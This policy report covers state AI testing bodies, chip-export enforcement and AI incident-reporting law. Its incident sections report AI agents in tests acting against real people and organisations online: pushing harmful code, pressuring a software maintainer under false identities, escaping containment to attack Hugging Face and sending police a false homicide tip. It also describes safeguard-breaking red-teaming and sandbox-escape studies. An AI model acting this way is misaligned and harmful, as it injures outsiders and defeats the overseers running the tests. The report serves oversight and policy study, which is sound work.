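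With 100 attempts, a success rate of 60 per cent would have an interval of roughly 50 to 70 per cent. Computing costs wouldn't rule out running that many. On a newer and harder UK AISI network, the median attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 100 would cost about $17,000, well under what IFP estimates one technical employee costs per month. Reading 100 records would take far more staff time. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves effort by ending a series of runs once the estimate is stable.

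More attempts on the same network also can't show how a model would do on a different one.

### A harder network

UK AISI built that newer network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

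A perfect record is stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. Five successes out of five is consistent with any true success rate above 48 per cent, and 20 out of 20 with any rate above 83 per cent.

Zero Energy was also easier to attack than most well-defended companies. It had no human security team, had one set of Windows protections turned off, and lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. Help from SpecterOps and the NCSC hadn't prevented the mistake, so expert review reduces errors in a test but doesn't remove them all. UK AISI disclosed the mistake along with the result.

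Irregular, a private company that tests models for developers, seems to have reached a different conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found serious weaknesses in a range of targets but had no success against "fully hardened" ones. The two results may not conflict, because the testers used different targets and probably meant different things by "hardened". But a minister who had read only one of them would have a very different idea of the danger from a minister who had read only the other.

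IFP's costing for CAISSI assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers can move on to other work. In cyber, however, UK AISI needed a harder network than The Last Ones within eight months of the date a model first completed an attack on it. A cyber team therefore probably needs funding to keep building tests, though tests in biology may last longer.

### Reporting the results

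Developers usually see the findings first. A New York Times journalist who visited UK AISI in 2026 watched its red team, which tries to get round models' safeguards, extract instructions for making a biological weapon from a chatbot. The team had also broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems and then report back (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, carried by The Indian Express).

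This is evidence that the testing has an effect, but it comes from the tester. UK AISI has described its safeguards work with Anthropic and OpenAI in more detail than its safeguards work with any other developer. A public list of the weaknesses it reported to each company, and when the company fixed each one, would show much more about the effect of its testing.

The Mythos findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. Anthropic hadn't released Mythos to the public, so defenders could read the results while few people could use the model. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out a week after the model's release, but four days before Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download it. Both were published faster than the 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out four weeks after release.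 UK AISI's publications list doesn't include the dates on which testers received each model, so it can't be used to calculate how long UK AISI has with a model before release, on average.

The clearest government use of the results has been in security advice. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and to assume that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was out of date. He also warned that the test didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that the advice was more urgent but not new.

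The public learned much less about the early tests. UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* found detailed reports on only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute had also published results for 22 anonymous models, in which 1.8 million attempts at misuse produced more than 62,000 harmful responses, or about one in every 29 attempts. A hospital choosing a chatbot can't make much use of these results without knowing which model is which. UK AISI named more models in 2026, including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra.

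Testing before release also misses models that developers use only internally. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. An institute that counts only released models could report complete coverage without having tested the most capable model.

### CAISSI's evaluations of Chinese models

The American centre's best-known published work is on Chinese models, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate them. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that, when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.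 Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow instructions an attacker had planted in the material they were working with.

These are large differences on questions that matter to businesses. But many users had already chosen DeepSeek's models before the warning came. By then, R1, one of the three models, had been out for about eight months, and downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

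When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His comments give readers a reason to check whether the centre chose tests that would favour American companies, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

The centre took more care in its next DeepSeek evaluation, published in May 2026. It committed to a set of tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, although in DeepSeek's own tests it scored close to models only two months old.

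The estimate comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The centre fitted these scores to all the results and converted ability to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

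The size of the gap depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted. The centre tested DeepSeek on nine benchmarks in five subjects and gave each subject equal weight. In mathematics and science, DeepSeek was close to Opus 4.6 and sometimes ahead of it. Most of the gap came from three benchmarks, one each in cyber, abstract reasoning and software engineering. Cyber and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so these three carry about half the total weight.

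Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a thinly sourced account, reports that a critic on the forum Hacker News called the evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to benchmarks that outsiders can't see. Keeping tests private prevents models from training on the answers, but it also prevents DeepSeek from checking the tests. UK AISI estimated from its cyber tests that two leading open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, lag by four to seven months. Both estimates could be right because the British one covers only cyber, but CAISI's "eight months behind" is less precise than it sounds.

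In the same evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which was awkward for the administration. In 2025 the centre had found an American model 35 per cent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's. Its willingness to publish the new finding is modest evidence that Lutnick's view of DeepSeek didn't decide the results.

The Kimi K3 report came out in July 2026, about six weeks after news of the White House's restrictions on the centre's publications, so the halt had at least one exception. The report says the testers could run only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model. On 41 tasks based on real weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying, but it never gained full control, while the leading models gained it on 20 tasks on average.

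CAISI also tests models for the government's own use. In March 2026, it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, evaluate models before officials use them. The agency didn't answer when FedScoop asked whether the results would be public (*GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*).

### NIST's evaluation platform

NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has a separate testing programme that does plan to publish named results. Its Information Technology Laboratory launched the programme, called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026. AITE runs models in a sealed environment on "blind" data, which their developers haven't seen.

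The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Under the evaluation plan, a public leaderboard will show each model's name, its scores and the uncertainty in those scores. Anyone who accepts the rules may take part (NIST, 2026).

AITE is a sounder way to compare models than letting each developer choose its own tests. But it is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can decline to take part. None of the first tasks measures whether a model can help with an attack, so AITE can't replace the reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing.

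### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Some of the AI agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI stopped the test and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days before staff noticed it.

The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that it was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

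GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions happened in a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's. The rates were therefore 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for other models. These figures can't be treated like the ten attempts on The Last Ones, because the runs weren't independent: one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

UK AISI had been studying whether models could escape from a sandbox, the sealed environment where they run. It published escape tests in March and, in April, an experiment in which an agent worked out which organisation was testing it. In July no agent broke out of the sandbox, because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools as a real attacker would. UK AISI had judged that access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as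 models improved.

The agents had also not been told what they could and couldn't do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to the agent without going out of bounds. No system monitored the agents as they worked, and general security monitoring caught the problem only afterwards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a private evaluator disclosed a similar failure on the same day, so inexperience in government can't be the main explanation.

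Testers switch off safeguards to see the worst that a model can do, so they need containment that works even if the model does it. A team should block internet access unless someone can justify it, limit any access it allows to the addresses the test needs, and have a system that can stop a run in progress. It should also check beforehand that the task can be solved by the intended route. UK AISI already applied tight network controls to its other evaluations, which makes their absence here harder to excuse.

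UK AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it, and published its account the next day. It worked with the affected website to remove what the agents had left behind and planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

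The pause lasted about two months, a long time given that UK AISI's own measurements show cyber ability doubling every few months. Weak containment can therefore reduce how much gets tested, as well as making tests less safe. After the incident, the team also began measuring how often models carry out unauthorised attacks of this kind. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

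### What only a state can supply

Private evaluators can do much of this work. The company Irregular tests unreleased models, and in its plan for CAISSI, IFP assigns few staff to testing general abilities because industry already does this well. Governments also sometimes need an independent evaluator to examine them, as when UK AISI asked METR for a review.

Governments have better information about attackers than private teams do. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile group has the people and equipment for an attack but lacks one skill. Testers who know this can check whether a model supplies that skill. A private team would have to guess from public reports, and might spend months testing whether a model helps with something the group can already do.

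IFP expects CAISI to develop its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risks with agencies that have relevant expertise, such as the Department of Energy. UK AISI draws some of its staff from the intelligence agencies and shares its findings with the security services.

If UK AISI uses secret information to conclude that a model gives dangerous help to a known group, outsiders can't check the claim about the group. A government could let a few security-cleared experts from outside the testing team review such cases. They would need to be free to tell ministers if they disagree with the finding.

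## How governments monitor AI chips and computing power

Testers can examine a model only if they know it exists, and a developer may train one for months before announcing it. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building with a very large power supply, which are harder to hide than software. Governments therefore ask developers to report large training runs, try to locate large data centres, and trace controlled chips after export.

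| Task | Who reports to whom | How officials can check | What goes unseen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of large training runs | Developers notify the European Commission or, in New York, register with DIGIT | Redo the calculation from the developer's records | Capable models below the threshold, and gains after training | In force in the EU, from January 2027 in New York. A US federal rule got no further than a proposal |
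| Knowing where large data centres are | In the EU, operators report energy use to a European database | Compare reports with power connections and site visits | Who rents the chips, and for what | Energy reports operate. US reports on computing clusters were only proposed |
| Tracing exported chips | Exporters file shipment records with the US government, and some must now report monthly to BIS | Visit the declared customer | Resale after the visit, and false customers | Visits operate. Compulsory location checks await legislation |

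### Estimating training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", and so gives its developer extra duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand the evidence for the developer's compute figure.

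For most language models, a simple formula gives a good first estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

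Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU threshold, but well under half of the 10²⁶ in New York's law.

A regulator can check such an estimate against the hardware. Meta reported using about 30.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, each of which can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed they would have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the estimate implies that they ran at about 35 per cent of their peak. Meta's own figure for the main training run was 38 to 43 per cent. At that rate, the job would have needed only 80 to 91 per cent of the reported hours. Restarts and later training may have used the rest. An official would probably need to know how training works to notice the gap and ask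 about it.

Choosing N, the parameter count, also takes some knowledge, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, while correctly counting only those used for each token gives 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is below it. A developer could overcount or undercount, by accident or on purpose, so the regulator needs someone who can catch the error by reading the model's design documents.

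Even a correct compute figure is becoming a less useful measure of a model's ability. Developers now do a lot of training after the main run, for example by having a model attempt thousands of problems and reinforcing what worked. The AI Act counts this training if it happens before release, but the formula misses much of it when D covers only the original text. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers and become more capable than expected from its own training compute.

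Computing power used at run time doesn't count towards the threshold. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an attempt at UK AISI's Last Ones network that used the full limit of 100 million tokens would take a model of Llama's size about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one part in 470,000 of its training compute. AI agents do better with more compute at run time, so a user can make a model more dangerous without changing its official compute figure.

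The threshold is still useful for choosing which models to look at first, because developers know in advance roughly how much compute they will use. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, though officials would first have to learn about the model from another source.

### The American reporting rule

The US federal government came close to having a broader system. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a draft rule under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Developers would have reported models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners would have reported computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI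 Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The reports would also have covered plans for the next six months.

A cluster of that size needs about 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The six-month plans mattered because a whole training run could start and finish between quarterly reports.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the reporting rule appears to have been dropped as a result. BIS's list of export control rules it issued up to September 2025 includes no final version. The list isn't conclusive, because the rule was based on a different law, but there is no sign that companies ever had to file the quarterly reports.

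### Finding data centres and their customers

Large data centres are easy to find because they need planning permission and grid connections, and they show up on satellite images. Their power supply also limits their computing power. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them.

The EU requires operators of all but small data centres to report their energy and water use every year. These reports are designed for environmental policy, so the AI Office can't use them to find out which chips a data centre contains or who is training a model on them. A data centre hosting one company's huge training run could use about as much electricity as one serving thousands of small businesses.

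In November 2026 BIS began to restrict the supply of advanced chips based on who a data centre's customers are. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a rule that requires a licence to supply these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will give a company based in China, Macau or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This equals about 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need just over a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

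BIS gets its information through a chain of private companies. The data centre checks who owns its customers, and the exporter keeps records of those checks and must treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. The system is weakest at establishing who the customer is. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company whose owners are hard to trace, or spread its work over separate data centres that each stay under the limit. The rule counts sites that share work as one, but an official has to discover the link first.

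The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if someone sends BIS a monthly report listing the product, quantity, destination and parent company. These reports could give BIS something like a register of American-owned AI chips in those countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres already serving the restricted companies have 90 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so the rule has no enforcement record yet. It may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote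 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual in an agency's press release about its own regulation.

### How BIS checks exported goods

BIS traces exports mainly by visiting customers. Specialists in Washington study shipping records and intelligence reports to pick risky shipments. An export control officer, usually based at an embassy, then visits to check whether the goods are there and what the customer is using them for. BIS rates the result favourable, unfavourable or unverified. An unfavourable or unverified rating should put the customer on a watch list, and an unfavourable one should also start an investigation.

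The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year to September 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The checks covered all controlled goods, not only AI chips. Overseas BIS officers did about 88 per cent of them. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), which works out at about 135 checks each.

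By July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. He said its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The request for the whole bureau was $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

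It is hard to say whether 669 is the right number. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2025 that BIS's funding had roughly doubled since 2013 and its positions had grown from 403 to 585, but that it had no long-term workforce plan. The bureau would also have to fill 370 new enforcement posts under the federal hiring rules that already slow CAISI.

More officers would not have fixed the failures that auditors found in June 2026. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong over five years. BIS's records showed 99 still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and specialists had failed to close the other 76 on time, leaving half of those open for more than a year. As a result, BIS left 13 Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results off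 its watch list and didn't start investigations in five cases. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the bureau's database can't alert anyone to an overdue check.

The audit also compares the 642 checks with 9.3 million exports, or one check for every 14,600. That ratio overstates the problem, since most of those exports were ordinary goods that nobody needs to trace. The unfinished paperwork is stronger evidence of poor performance, because BIS had already paid for most of those visits and then failed to act on what its officers found.

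A second audit, of controls on Russia and Belarus, found similar problems with choosing shipments and following up. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General made six recommendations in that audit, and BIS agreed with four.

### Penalties and smuggling cases

BIS cites the rise in its penalties from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and in indictments from 112 to 162, as proof of tougher enforcement. But a $95 million settlement with Cadence, a chip-design software company, made up most of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025, and a $252 million settlement over chipmaking equipment dominated early 2026. Both cases were serious, but neither involved smuggled AI chips. Because the totals depend on one or two settlements a year, they are a poor measure of how likely BIS is to catch smugglers.

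Smugglers usually send chips through a buyer in a country where the sale is legal. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips and gone on to Malaysia. That December, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In that case, workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, so a customs officer who relied on labels would have missed the chips.

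The largest case so far came in March 2026. Prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, and two other men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The co-founder denies the charges.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. If a chip with its share of a server costs about $35,000, the Super Micro case involved about 71,000 chips, or between 4 and 25 per cent of the total. The range is wide because nobody knows the total, so BIS can't work out what share of smuggled chips it detects. Nvidia, by contrast, called the diversion found so far "insignificant" in a statement to MIT Technology Review.

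The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers, shows how long officials can take to act after they become suspicious. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the government's timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and its agents inspected a site and interviewed an executive in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, but its decision did not bind other suppliers. The department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection and amid a scandal over Nvidia's ties to the company.

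Former officials blame the department's leaders. Four people familiar with its enforcement arm told CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* that dozens of investigations had stalled and that frustrated investigators had begun taking cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called claims that he had interfered "completely false". The sources are anonymous and some may have grievances, but the public record supports part of their account. BIS added no companies to the Entity List for 13 months after 9 October 2025. (Some of the sources put the gap at 18 months, which the official register contradicts.)

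The department also assigned some BIS agents to guard Lutnick, citing threats against him. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reports that three or four agents, out of fewer than 200, typically guarded him at a time. Losing 2 per cent of the bureau's agents wouldn't explain a year without listings, and nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a particular case. The inspector general opened an evaluation of the bureau's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November.

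Leadership has also slowed legal exports. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) reports that some exporters have waited more than a year, and that current and former employees told NPR Kessler personally screens every licence application. BIS gives an average of 62 days for 2025. Both can be true because the average covers about 30,500 applications, most of them unrelated to China. Hiring 370 more enforcement staff wouldn't speed up licensing decisions while Kessler screens every application.

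### Checking a chip's location

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require companies to keep verifying the location of advanced chips, whereas a single visit shows only where a chip is that day. Companies could use inspections, company declarations or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Declarations would add little to the existing paperwork, so the bill's value depends heavily on which method companies use.

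One way to use signals is to time them. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip answers using a secret key, and the server measures the delay:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's response within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. Slow networks make a chip seem farther away than it is, which will cause some false alarms, but they can't make it seem closer. A smuggler could still keep the chip offline or, if its security allowed, copy its key to another device. BIS would therefore need people to investigate chips that stop responding.

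The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. The company already sells a monitoring tool that can show customers which country their chips are in. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) also reports that a Washington research centre found signals to be the cheapest of the three methods and the hardest to evade.

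Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence act. Congress still had to pass it. The system would locate chips but couldn't switch off a stolen one. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating.

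### What nuclear inspections can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear sites for more than 60 years. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors verify these declarations by counting items, weighing and measuring samples, and reviewing seals and camera footage. A few hundred inspectors cover about 1,300 facilities and other locations. The safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, close to what the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spends on enforcing all its export controls.

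The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which someone might make one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to discover a loss within about a month if the material could quickly be used in a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched uranium. The annual report of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the number of visits and penalties, but not how many chips could disappear, or for how long, before someone noticed.

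Chip inspectors could adopt such goals and the sampling methods that go with them. Suppose that a data centre should hold 100,000 chips and 1,000 have gone. If inspectors check a random sample of n chips by serial number, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips recorded at a large site are missing, a random check of 30 has a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, and a check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. Inspectors therefore don't need to count every chip, provided that they choose the sample themselves and the operator can't borrow chips from a nearby site to replace missing ones.

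In some ways chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. Very few factories make the most advanced ones, so a government could start counting them there, and each chip can have a unique identifier, while uranium often moves as powder or gas that inspectors have to weigh. But chips give off no radiation that would help inspectors find a hidden stock, and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase. They also lose value within a few years, so a check that comes two years late is almost worthless. Unlike nuclear material, chips can also be used remotely, so a company in China can train a model on chips that stay in Malaysia and pass every inspection.

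Legal access is the hardest feature of nuclear inspections to copy. Most countries have accepted IAEA inspections under a treaty, whereas officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) need cooperation from a foreign government and often from the customer they suspect. No treaty gives anyone the right to inspect data centres for AI chips.

Even with that access, the IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War because inspectors concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared. Governments then agreed on a stronger protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that choose to join. The agency did better in North Korea in 1992, when inspectors found from samples that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

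## How governments receive and investigate AI incident reports

Officials who deal with AI incidents usually have to wait for someone to report them, because most of the evidence is in the records of the company that ran the model. Chip inspectors are less dependent on reports, since they can visit a data centre even if its owner hasn't admitted to losing any chips.

A company has to notice the incident, decide whether the law requires a report, and file one before the deadline. An official then has to judge how urgent the report is and pass it to someone who can investigate. If all goes well, the company fixes the fault and its competitors learn enough to avoid it. Company employees do all the work up to the filing, so months can pass before any official is involved.

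### Detection and the reporting clock

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic took 72 days to notice, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by the co-founder of a security company. Anthropic told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay, Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

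Reporting deadlines generally start when the company discovers an incident, so even a 24-hour deadline wouldn't have shortened those 72 days. A company that monitors its agents badly can obey the law and still report an incident months after it happens. It may even be better off than a competitor that monitors more closely and so has more incidents to report.

Victims sometimes notice an incident first. Hugging Face detected, contained and publicly announced the July attack on its systems, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI disclosed the following week that its own AI had carried out the attack. Hugging Face is a technology company that can recognise an intrusion, but a police force that receives a plausible tip through its website has little reason to suspect that it came from an AI test.

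### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

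The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. The table compares the duties in force with those still to come.

| Law and status | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Power to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | AI Office can demand information and evaluate the model |
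| California SB 53, in force | Cal OES | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Cal OES reviews reports; the attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | DIGIT | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | DIGIT reviews reports; the attorney general can sue |
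| Australia, proposed | Undecided | "Misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" suggested | Undecided | "Significant penalties" | Independent evaluation of models proposed |

Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Illinois has a law much like New York's, and that it also takes effect at the start of 2027. They conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states share.

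The EU's reporting deadline is vague, but the code of practice for developers sets specific time limits. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days if an incident disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates and a final report, so the first report can be a short notice sent before the company fully understands what happened.

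The United States has no general federal requirement to report dangerous AI behaviour, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned during the summer's incidents, though Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October. All 50 states have data breach laws, but these apply only when certain kinds of personal information are exposed. A developer may have no duty to tell anyone about alarming behaviour in a test if there was no breach and no customer was injured.

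### The Hugging Face attack

The wording of SB 53 supports California's view that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. Nobody reported a death or an injury. The deception clause comes closest to applying, because the agents escaped the environment OpenAI had built to contain them. But escaping a developer's test environment probably does not amount to deceiving the developer.

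OpenAI notified the EU AI Office of the break-in, although it may not have been legally required to. The break-in didn't obviously cause serious harm to property or disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding. By signing the code of practice, however, OpenAI had at least promised to report serious breaches.

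The EU did better than California here partly because OpenAI chose to notify it. The EU's legal powers mattered more after the notice arrived. By mid-October, the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Cal OES had no report to assess, and if it had received an inadequate one, it couldn't have demanded a better one.

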